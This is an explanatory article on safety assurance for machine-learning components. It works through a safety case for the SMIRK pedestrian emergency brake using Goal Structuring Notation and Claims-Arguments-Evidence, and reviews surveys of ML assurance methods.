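# Safety assurance of AI systems: what the surveys found and how assurance cases work

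## What safety assurance means, and why learned components are different

Safety assurance means gathering evidence and making an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It developed in industries where a failure can kill people, such as nuclear power, aerospace and chemicals. Its usual product is a safety case, a document that links the safety claim to its evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use an example from aerospace to point out that tests supply only some of that evidence. Engineers test how propellers withstand bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm.

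Those industries developed their methods for machines and for software that people write line by line. Many systems now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and the older methods are poorly suited to them.

### An emergency brake with a learned pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency brake that stops a simulated Audi A4 when it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team published the software, 185 GB of images and annotations, and a complete safety case for the learned component, so outsiders can inspect nearly everything.

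A radar detects objects ahead, and a short program calculates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. If the detector reports a person, a second learned component compares the image with the training data, and hand-written rules check whether the result is plausible (for example, a pedestrian should not be in mid-air). If the combined confidence is above a threshold, the car brakes, always at full power.

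The detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Borg and colleagues generated images of simulated people crossing a road or walking along it, labelled the person's position in each, and ran a training procedure that adjusted the weights to fit these examples. They never wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, but they did specify that the detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss at most 7% of them within 50 metres.

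### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The usual vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | In the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to health, property or the environment | A pedestrian's injury or death |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The brake can miss a pedestrian |
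| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose someone or something to a hazard | A person is in the path of the car |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The detector finds nobody and the car drives on |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often misses lead to injury, and how bad the injuries are |
| Residual risk | The risk left after all risk reduction measures | The misses that still occur when the detector meets its targets |

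Suppose a woman walks onto the road in front of a car doing 70 km/h, the highest speed for which SMIRK's developers make any claim. Four seconds from impact, with about 78 metres to go, the radar has picked her up and the software sends a camera image to the detector. The detector misses her, so the later steps don't run and no brake signal goes out. The camera delivers ten images a second, and the detector could still find her in a later one. But if it keeps missing her and the driver does not brake or steer in time, the car hits her at close to full speed.

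ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm along similar lines, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity and high in controllability, since the driver can still brake. They identified an opposite hazard, ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard because the detector has mistaken a traffic cone or an animal for a person. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A detector that reports people more readily will miss fewer pedestrians but cause more ghost braking.

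A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 followed much the same path on a real road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking towards her phone. Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. They found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

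That finding is relevant to SMIRK's "high" controllability rating, which is an assumption about how people will behave. The Tempe operator did not behave as Uber's design required. The cases differ, though, because she was supervising a car that drove itself, while SMIRK's driver is still driving.

No brake removes the risk entirely, but a system can still be safe under the ISO/IEC definition, which is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, according to the current values of society. A detector that just meets SMIRK's 7% target still misses the pedestrian in seven of every hundred images that show one nearby. Most such misses should be harmless, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, and a further requirement limits how often the detector may miss the same person repeatedly. But consecutive images look alike,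 so misses are likely to come in runs. Some risk remains, and someone has to accept it or pay to reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues say this party is usually called the risk owner or duty holder.

British workplace law requires duty holders to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own inspectors, takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The duty holder weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and must act unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

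This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. For example, if a second camera would halve the number of missed pedestrians, a manufacturer could not leave it out merely because its cost slightly exceeded its benefit. Even so, HSE warns its staff that people will still sometimes get hurt when a risk is ALARP.

### The system boundary and the operating domain

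"The brake is safe" means very little until someone says what counts as the brake and where the car will drive.

The first of these is the system boundary. Borg and colleagues draw theirs around the recognition component (the two learned models and the software that connects them), leaving out the radar, the camera and the car's brakes. Their requirements apply only when the radar has already reported an object less than four seconds away, so the component could meet all of them even if the radar had failed. Someone else has to show that the radar is safe. The team also assumes that other systems deal with large animals and keep the car in its lane.

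Changing a system's boundary can invalidate earlier evidence about its safety. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and Uber deactivated both while its own driving system was in control. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy. Any safety evidence Volvo had was for the car it sold, which was a different system from the one Uber tested.

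The operating domain is the set of conditions for which the developer claims safety. SMIRK's is deliberately tiny, because the team wanted to complete a whole safety case:

- single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, with clear lane markings;
- a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic;
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h;
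- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and clean sensors.

The detector also only has to recognise people who are upright. The claim does not cover someone lying in the road, two people walking together, or anyone at dusk. A safety case for SMIRK, however good its evidence, would not cover a crash like the one in Tempe for several reasons. That crash happened at night on a multi-lane avenue and involved a bicycle, and the car had approached at 45 mph (72 km/h).

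### Verification, validation, certification and evaluation

People often use several other words as if they meant assurance.

Verifying a system means checking it against its specification. Borg and colleagues verify their detector by running it on images not used in its training and checking whether it misses more than 7% of nearby pedestrians.

To validate it is to check that the specification was right in the first place. Four seconds' warning is only useful if the car can stop in that time, so the team worked out braking distances at different speeds. Uber's design had a hole at this level. Fortune (2019) quoted an NTSB report as finding that it "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A car that matched such a design perfectly would pass verification and still endanger anyone who crossed away from a crosswalk. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation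 data", by which they mean images for tuning a model during development. That is a different thing.)

Certification is acceptance by an authority, as when a regulator approves a car model for sale. A system can have a finished safety case without being certified. SMIRK, for example, has a finished safety case, but its developers state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

Evaluation produces a score. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars, had given the Honda CR-V an "advanced" rating for stopping for pedestrians at night, using dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) describes tests in which researchers dressed an adult dummy in other clothes and drove at it in the dark at 25 mph. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing,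 the CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its runs. The CR-V's earlier rating was accurate for the test IIHS had run, but an assurance argument would have had to include reasons why that test was good enough for the people who are actually on the road at night.

The British government uses "assurance" more loosely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats AI assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. Trustworthiness here includes legal compliance and responsible use as well as safety, so a firm that sells "AI assurance" may never have assessed a physical hazard. The roadmap counts 524 companies in the British AI assurance market.

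### Where the detector differs from ordinary software

Conventional software assurance depends on engineers deriving a requirement that addresses a hazard, refining it into a design and then into code, and checking each step against the one before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined what happens to this process when training replaces some of the programming.

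The first difference is that a learned component lacks a complete specification. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear enough requirement at the top level, but the next level down is a set of examples, which is always incomplete. SMIRK's developers trained their detector on three simulated adults and kept back a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker for the final tests, so none of the training examples showed that a child is a pedestrian. More examples would help, but Salay and colleagues suspect that no set of rules fully captures a human category like "pedestrian". Partial rules are still possible, such as their rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would eliminate some false alarms.

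Learned components are also harder to trace to their requirements. In a conventional program, an assessor can point to the lines that carry out a requirement. Borg and colleagues can trace requirements only as far as the data. Their requirement to recognise people in any upright pose leads to a requirement for images from every angle. But no particular weight in the model is responsible for recognising people from behind, so an assessor has to rely on the model's measured error rate, which is a statistical estimate and may differ from the error rate on the road.

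Harm can also occur when no part has broken. The NTSB ruled out the mechanical condition of Uber's car as a factor. Engineers disagree somewhat about how new this problem is. Salay and colleagues count a wrong answer from a learned component as an ordinary software failure, which existing failure analysis can handle. They worry more about drivers who trust the automation too much and stop watching, since then nothing has malfunctioned. Borg and colleagues emphasize that a system can satisfy the rules about malfunctions and still be hazardous because it does not perceive its surroundings well enough. On either view, a search for broken parts will not find the problem.

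Behaviour can change with conditions in ways that are hard to predict. According to IIHS, pedestrian emergency brakes cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. In its clothing tests, a Honda slowed by 95% for a dummy in white under dim street lighting, but by only 62% when the lighting was twice as bright. IIHS could not say why the Honda and a Mazda struggled with reflective strips, so these results are weak evidence about learned components in particular. Still, one would fear this pattern from a component trained on only a sample of the world, especially since dangerous cases tend to be rare in the sample.

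SMIRK's second learned component helps to reject images unlike the training data, which protects against ghost braking. But if the system rejects an image of a person in unusual clothes, the car does not brake.

Finally, retraining may invalidate earlier evidence. If SMIRK missed children, the obvious remedy would be to add children to the training images and retrain it. A programmer who fixes a bug changes a few lines and can often work out which tests to repeat. Training can change all the weights, and Salay and colleagues note that retraining even on the same data may produce a different model. The new detector might find children but miss some of the adults that the old one found. Test results for the old detector can't show whether this has happened, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

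### Why ISO 26262 was not enough

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, follows the conventional chain. Developers analyse the hazards and give each a level from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. The level determines how rigorous the work must be, including which software techniques the standard recommends. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", which excludes harm caused by a driver trusting the system too much.

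Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition, 34 of which are for individual units of code. About 40% of those 34 don't apply to a learned component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes is irrelevant to a neural network, which has no variable names. Other techniques would need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. Tests that treat the unit as a closed box can be used unchanged.

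The 40% is a count of techniques, made by three researchers, and doesn't measure how much each one contributes to safety. Losing a naming rule does no harm in itself, but the rule helps people understand the code and spot mistakes, and the detector has no ready substitute for that. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique and let developers meet it by other means. They would also require fault tolerance, for example two recognisers with different models and training sets, because they doubt that more data alone can bring the error rate low enough for the most dangerous functions. They advise against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because an assessor then has no separate components to examine.

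A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, adapted each to components trained on labelled examples, and proposed new ones where it found gaps. *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) concluded that the methods ISO 26262 suggests are not sufficient for applications based on machine learning. Those methods still apply to the ordinary code in such applications, such as the programs in SMIRK that compute the time to collision and send the brake signal.

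## The assurance case: claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When that property is acceptable safety, engineers call the case a safety case. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, the York safety engineer Tim Kelly (2003) explains that the usual definition includes the words "acceptably" and "context" because absolute safety is unobtainable and almost anything, even a house brick, can be dangerous in the wrong setting.

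People can mistake other documents, such as test reports and risk registers, for a safety case. A test report for SMIRK would give the detector's error rate on the test images, but would not explain why missing 7% of nearby pedestrians is good enough. A risk register, which safety engineers usually call a hazard log, would list missed pedestrians and ghost braking with the measures against each, but not the reasons those measures are sufficient.

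A compliance checklist is a little closer, because it has reasoning behind it. Whoever wrote a prescriptive standard believed that following it makes a system safer to some degree, so Kelly regards its requirements as a third party's safety argument. But that argument often stays unwritten. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which contain 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explicit rationale for them. Developers may use alternative methods if they can show that these satisfy the objectives, which is hard when the purpose of each objective isn't written down. Salay and colleagues asked for ISO 26262 to state the purpose of each technique because of the same difficulty.

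An unwritten argument can still be a good one. Rushby could find no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than faulty requirements. He argues for writing the argument down because this record becomes weaker evidence as new systems differ more from their predecessors.

A safety case draws on all these documents and adds the reasoning that connects them. When Kelly reviewed industrial safety cases, he often found hundreds of pages of analysis with hardly any explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He concluded that an organisation can have a document called "the Safety Case" that lacks the reasoning a safety case needs.

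### Where the method came from

According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, lists three accidents that prompted a rethink of safety management: the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957, and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. The companies involved had safety standards but had not systematically shown that they had thought through their own hazards. Before Piper Alpha, an offshore operator could claim to be safe by satisfying the regulator's code. The rules that followed made operators responsible for producing the safety argument themselves.

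Early safety cases were prose reports. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the idea of organising it around individual claims to the 1990s. Researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram, in the early 1990s. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis set out a method for using GSN, and a group of users published a common standard in November 2011. Meanwhile, Adelard, a London consultancy, developed a second notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

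*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that GSN is now the more widely used of the two, and traces all such notations back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.

### Toulmin's model of argument

In the 1950s Toulmin proposed a way of laying out everyday arguments, which rarely have the form of a proof. An argument about SMIRK's detector would have these parts:

- The claim is the conclusion: the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
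- The grounds are the particular facts offered for it: the detector missed no more than 7% of the nearby pedestrians in the test images.
- The warrant is the general rule that leads from the grounds to the claim: an error rate measured on a fair sample is close to the error rate overall.
- The backing is the reason to trust the warrant, which here is the statistical theory of sampling.
- The qualifier gives the strength of the conclusion, such as "probably".
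- The rebuttal names the circumstances in which the conclusion would not follow, for example if the test images are easier than real roads.

Two engineers can agree on the grounds here and still disagree about the claim, because one doubts that the images are a fair sample. Toulmin's layout makes it easy to see that this doubt concerns the warrant, so a second test on similar images would not settle it.

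Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on safety engineering is unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. Classical logic keeps the reasoning separate from the subject matter, so anyone who accepts "A" and "A implies B" must accept "B", whatever A and B stand for. In Toulmin's scheme the warrant depends on the field, so nobody can check the reasoning without also judging the engineering. Rushby would rather adapt logic to uncertain arguments than give up this separation. But the two views are partly compatible, since one can write the warrant as an extra premise ("the test images are a fair sample") and then reason from it logically. Bloomfield and Rushby later recommended something very similar.

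### Goal Structuring Notation

The current definition of GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. The notation has six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how lower goals support a higher one | Argument by addressing each identified hazard |
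| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Detector test results |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition, or a reference that fixes the scope | SMIRK's operating domain |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The radar works |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | ISO 26262 also starts from hazards |

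The names can confuse newcomers. A "goal" is a statement that something is already true, and a "solution" is simply a pointer to evidence.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A solid-headed arrow means that the lower element supports the upper one, and a hollow-headed arrow links a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions or justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not yet developed that part of the argument.

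Contexts and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to. If the top goal has the context "daylight", every goal under it is also limited to daylight. A justification applies only to its own element. Strategies are commentary, and SCSC recommends writing them so that a reader could delete them all without breaking the chain of claims. An author who hides a claim in a strategy, such as "argument by reliable radar", leaves that claim unsupported.

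Kelly, one of GSN's developers, reports that the notation has helped engineers, assessors and regulators to understand safety arguments and agree on them faster. He lists projects that used it, including the Eurofighter's avionics and London's Jubilee line extension, but gives no measurements. SCSC does not claim that drawing an argument in GSN makes it true. The diagram only puts the argument in a form that others can challenge.

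### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

The three main elements of CAE are claims, arguments and evidence. Claims correspond to goals in GSN, and evidence corresponds to solutions. An argument node between them explains why the lower items establish the higher one. The two notations differ mostly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows. Rushby sees a bigger difference in emphasis: the text of a CAE argument node can be quite long because it has to justify the step, while a GSN author tries to express the argument through the structure.

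To give authors less freedom to go wrong, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived a set of standard steps. There are five:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, for example by hazard, by component or by operating condition. "The brake is safe" becomes one claim about missed pedestrians and another about ghost braking.
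- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something else that can stand in for it. An author might infer how the detector performs on the road from its performance in a simulator.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The detector rarely misses people nearby" becomes "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres".
- **Calculation** works out a value in one claim from the values in others, such as a stopping distance from a speed and a rate of braking.
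- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to evidence, such as a test report.

A block also reminds the author of the conditions that make the step valid. For substitution, the author needs reason to believe that the simulator resembles the road closely enough, and for decomposition, that the parts cover the whole. Such conditions are called side claims in CAE. GSN has larger templates, called argument patterns, that cover all or a large part of an argument. Rushby observes that the conditions for these patterns are harder to state because more can go wrong inside a pattern.

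### A small case for the emergency brake

Kelly's method builds a case from the top down in six steps:

1. Identify the goal.
2. State the basis on which the goal makes sense.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. State the basis of the strategy.
5. Carry out the strategy, which produces new goals, and return to step 1 for each of them.
6. When a goal is simple enough, support it directly with evidence.

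SCSC demonstrates the steps on a fictional factory press. Applying them to SMIRK produces a much simpler case than the one its developers published, but with the same main elements.

The top goal is that the brake is acceptably safe in its operating domain. SCSC warns against "jumping ahead" at this point. An author who started with "the detector is 93% accurate" would not have to explain why that accuracy matters.

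The basis of the goal (step 2) is a description of the operating domain and the exact version of the brake. SCSC lets the author leave "acceptably safe" undefined here, on the grounds that the argument underneath will show what it means. This is convenient but a little dangerous, because the author can then let "acceptably safe" mean whatever the available evidence shows. Referring to an agreed level of tolerable risk would prevent this.

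The obvious strategy (step 3) is to deal with each hazard separately. The press example also has a second strategy, which is to show compliance with all applicable standards. The strategy by hazard depends on a list of hazards and on the assumption that the list is complete (step 4). It produces one new goal per hazard (step 5), and the author repeats the steps for each goal until the goals are simple enough for evidence to support them (step 6).

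- Goal G1: The emergency brake is acceptably safe in its operating domain.
  - Context C1: The operating domain (one pedestrian, clear daylight, country roads, up to 70 km/h)
  - Context C2: The design description of the brake, including its version number
  - Strategy S1: Argument by addressing each identified hazard
    - Context C3: The list of identified hazards (missed pedestrians and ghost braking)
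    - Assumption A1: The list contains every credible hazard.
    - Goal G2: The brake sufficiently reduces the risk of hitting a pedestrian.
      - Assumption A2: The radar reports every pedestrian in the car's path at least four seconds before impact.
      - Goal G4: The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
        - Solution Sn1: Detector test results on single images
      - Goal G5: The detector rarely misses the same pedestrian several times in a row.
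        - Solution Sn2: Detector test results on sequences of images
      - Goal G6: The car can stop from 70 km/h in less than 50 metres.
        - Solution Sn3: Braking-distance calculations
    - Goal G3: The risk from ghost braking is sufficiently low.
      - Goal G7: The second learned component rejects images unlike the training data.
        - Solution Sn4: Test results for the second learned component
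      - Goal G8: The hand-written rules reject implausible detections.
        - Solution Sn5: Code review of the rules

Authors often discover at this stage that the evidence does not quite support the claim above it. SCSC advises looking for better evidence and, if there is none, weakening the claim and then working back up the structure to see which higher claims have to change. In SMIRK, for example, all the test images come from a simulator, so strictly speaking Sn1 supports a version of G4 about simulated pedestrians. G2 and G1 then have to be about simulated pedestrians too, and the top goal becomes "the brake is acceptably safe in the simulator".

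### Reasoning steps and evidence steps

The case contains two kinds of step, and Bloomfield and Rushby apply different standards to them. In a reasoning step, claims support another claim, as G2 and G3 support G1. In an evidence step, something that happened in the world supports a claim, as the test results support G4.

They want reasoning steps to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher claim must be true. In an inductive step, the lower claims only make the higher one likely. Many steps in ordinary assurance cases are inductive, so reviewers have to guess why the higher claim might still be false. Making a step deductive forces the author to write those reasons down as side claims.

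The step from G2 and G3 to G1 shows what this involves. Assumption A1 already states that there are no other hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme it would become a side claim with evidence of its own, such as a record of the hazard analysis. But the step has a second gap. A split by hazard is deductive only if safety against each hazard adds up to safety overall, and there are at least two ways in which this could fail for the brake:

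- Each risk might be tolerable by itself while their sum is not.
- The two sets of tests might have used different confidence thresholds, a low one for missed pedestrians and a high one for ghost braking. The team could then have no single setting that passes both.

The second problem is easy to miss in the diagram because G2 and G3 look independent there. The remedy is to add another side claim that both sets of results come from the same software with the same threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby include a similar condition in their example, where one subclaim about a test process is that the tested software is the actual software. Retraining a learned component is enough to make that subclaim false.

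Evidence steps cannot be deductive, because evidence is an observation, not a statement that is true or false, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough to support the claim. However many test images the detector has handled correctly, it may still do worse on the next thousand. An author can, however, keep the evidence step small. G4 is about pedestrians in the operating domain, but the test report covers only those in the test images, so the author should insert a goal between the two: "The detector missed at most 7% of nearby pedestrians in the test images." The report supports this goal almost beyond dispute. The difficult part, that the test images are a fair sample of the operating domain, becomes a side claim of the reasoning step above.

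Writing "the test images are a fair sample" in a box does not make the detector safer, and nobody can prove the statement. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of a safety case are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion is too. They also accept inductive steps where nothing better is possible, and early in development, when a case is bound to have holes. They suggest marking these steps with an unsupported side claim that amounts to "something missing here", as a reminder. They promise that doubts will "have nowhere to hide". This seems a fair description of G4, where the doubt is as large as before but a reviewer now knows to ask how the team chose its images.

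Notation is of limited help here. Rushby complains that neither GSN nor CAE precisely defines how assumptions work. He suggests that a subclaim should rely only on those that come before it, because if every subclaim could assume that all its neighbours were true, two subclaims could each be justified by assuming the other.

### Removing an assumption

Suppose the radar sometimes fails to report a person, so assumption A2 is false. Without a radar report, the detector never runs.

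Since an assumption in GSN covers everything below it, the author has to recheck G4, G5 and G6. All three still hold, because the detector's error rate on the images it receives and the car's stopping distance are unchanged. G2 is no longer supported, because a brake cannot reduce the risk to a pedestrian who never appears in the images its detector receives. G1 depends on G2, so it is unsupported too. The branch on ghost braking (G3, G7 and G8) is unaffected.

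| Claim | Without assumption A2 |
|---|---|
| G1: the brake is acceptably safe | Falls, because it needs G2 |
| G2: the brake sufficiently reduces the risk of hitting a pedestrian | Falls |
| G3: the risk from ghost braking is sufficiently low | Stands |
| G4, G5: the detector meets its targets | Stand |
| G6: the car can stop in time | Stands |
| G7, G8: the checks reject bad detections | Stand |

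A claim "falls" when the case no longer gives a reason to believe it. The claim could still be true, for instance if the radar fails so rarely that the extra risk is tolerable. One way to repair the case is to show that failures are this rare, by replacing A2 with a goal about how often the radar fails and supporting that goal with evidence from the radar's manufacturer. The other way is to narrow G1 and G2 to pedestrians the radar has reported, as SMIRK's developers did with their own requirements.

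The removal doesn't weaken any test result in the case, but the top claim is no longer supported. A reader who had only the test reports couldn't tell.

### Common faults

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers check three published safety cases for bad reasoning. The reviewers counted 29 fallacies in a case from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, for flying aircraft with less vertical distance between them. They counted 14 in Eurocontrol's preliminary case for managing the whole of its airspace as a single system, and 2 in a case for a radioactive waste store in a Swiss clay formation.

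These counts are rough. Only four of the 29 fallacies in the first case were found by both reviewers, partly because one of them stopped marking a faulty inference after its first few appearances while the other marked it every time. The reviewers also judged only the form of the arguments, so a high count doesn't mean that the airspace was unsafe. They read the GSN parts of both Eurocontrol cases, but found the Swiss case, which was in bulleted prose, the most compelling. Three cases are too few to compare notations, but they show that an argument can be neatly laid out in GSN and still contain a lot of bad reasoning.

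Greenwell and colleagues used these findings and five general lists of fallacies to compile a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight categories. Four faults are especially relevant to the brake.

**Evidence with no argument.** An author who puts "detector test results" directly under "the brake is acceptably safe" leaves the reader to work out the hazards, the targets and the role of the radar. SCSC calls such a gap a "leap of faith". Feakins and colleagues found one in a published framework for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. GSN allows a goal to rest directly on a solution, but this is a problem when the claim goes well beyond what the evidence can show, as a claim of "no risk" nearly always does.

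A related fault is citing evidence that supports some other claim, which was the most common fallacy in the vertical-distance case. The authors gave four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the flight crew training design was valid, but only one was relevant. The others stated that various parts of the training had been specified, which would be equally true of bad training.

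**Circularity.** Greenwell and colleagues distinguish a circular argument, which uses its claim as one of its own premises, from a circular definition, which makes the claim trivially true. An argument is circular if it says that a brake is safe because it meets its requirements, and that the requirements are right because a brake that meets them is safe. A definition would be circular if a team counted as pedestrians only the people its detector had found, since the detector could then never miss a pedestrian. GSN's ban on loops catches a circular argument only when the author draws an arrow back to the same box. If the author restates the claim in different words, a human reader has to notice the circularity.

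**The split in the small case above omits a hazard.** It covers missed pedestrians and ghost braking, but Salay and colleagues worried that a driver who comes to trust the brake may stop watching the road. The brake could then meet G2 and G3 while the driver reacts to fewer pedestrians than before. Assumption A1 is therefore false, and the argument for G1 fails even if every other goal is met.

Sometimes a split covers all the parts but omits the interactions between them. One of the arguments for the whole European airspace divided it by geographic area. Neither that argument nor its companion covered the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring areas. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, which means inferring that the whole is safe because its parts are safe, without examining how the parts interact. The brake's shared confidence threshold is the same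 kind of interaction.

The taxonomy lists treating "no failure found" as "no failure exists" under arguing from ignorance. This is the hardest of the four to judge, because a search that finds nothing is sometimes good evidence. It depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one. In the Swiss case, one reviewer marked a passage as arguing from ignorance, but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

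For simple tests, one can calculate how strongly a result supports a claim. If a detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians, its chance of missing none in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 images, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a detector misses fewer than 1%. On 300 images the chance drops to about 5%, but only if the images are independent, which 300 consecutive images from SMIRK's camera would not be. The images also have to include the dangerous cases, because even a million images of adults would not reveal that a detector misses children.

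The wording of a test result also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that "passed *N* tests" is true of nearly any system tested for long enough, since it does not exclude failures along the way. An author needs to claim that the system passed *N* tests in succession and that nobody observed any other failures.

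## What the surveys of AI safety assurance covered and found

The small safety case for the emergency brake depended on a claim that its test images are a fair sample of the operating domain. Several groups of researchers have surveyed the field to find out what methods exist for supporting such claims, and they disagree somewhat about what is missing.

The most useful starting point is *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021), in which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson surveyed the methods that can supply evidence about learned components for an assurance case. They call it the first survey of its kind. It first appeared as a preprint in 2019, so it covers older work than its publication date suggests.

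Schwalbe and Schels started from ISO 26262 and looked for methods to fill the gaps it leaves when part of a car uses machine learning. In *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied research on argument patterns, the reusable templates for assurance cases, mostly by counting papers, citations and keywords.

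| Survey | Subject | Literature covered | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Evidence about learned components for assurance cases | Over two decades of research, with more than 190 works cited | Stage of development |
| Schwalbe and Schels | Safety arguments for machine learning where ISO 26262 falls short | Methods that could support such an argument | Life-cycle phase, with certification in mind |
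| A systematic review of certification research | How to certify safety-critical systems that use machine learning | 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 | Technique |
| A survey of industry and transport | Building safety-critical systems with AI | Work on traditional functional safety through to autonomous systems | Challenges, techniques and methods |
| Odu and colleagues | Trends in research on argument patterns | 92 papers from January 2003 to October 2023, from five databases and their citation links | Year, venue, keyword, country |

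### Four stages and fourteen desired properties

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a learned component into four stages. In data management, engineers collect, label and process data, and set some aside for independent tests. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In model verification, they check the trained model against its requirements, using data it has not seen, and return to an earlier stage if it fails. In model deployment, they build the verified model into a larger system, monitor it and update it. They can then use data from operation to repeat the process.

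For each stage, they define the properties its product should have. The product is first data sets, then a model, then verification results, and finally a component at work inside a system. They match about 60 methods to these properties and list 35 open challenges.

| Stage | Desired property | Meaning | Open challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant | The data match the behaviour wanted in the operating domain | 3 |
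| | Complete | The samples are suitably spread over the possible inputs | 3 |
| | Balanced | Classes and features occur in suitable proportions | 3 |
| | Accurate | Measurements and labels reflect reality | 2 |
| Model learning | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter in the deployed system | 4 |
| | Robust | It still performs well when inputs differ from the training data | 2 |
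| | Reusable | The model, or part of it, can serve in another system | 2 |
| | Interpretable | It produces material that helps people analyse its outputs | 2 |
| Model verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover all requirements, operating conditions and earlier properties | 3 |
| | Contextually relevant | The checks correspond to things that matter where the system is used | 3 |
| | Comprehensible | The people who use the results can understand them | 2 |
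| Model deployment | Fit for purpose | The model suits this particular system | 2 |
| | Tolerable | The system can cope with the model's occasional wrong outputs | 3 |
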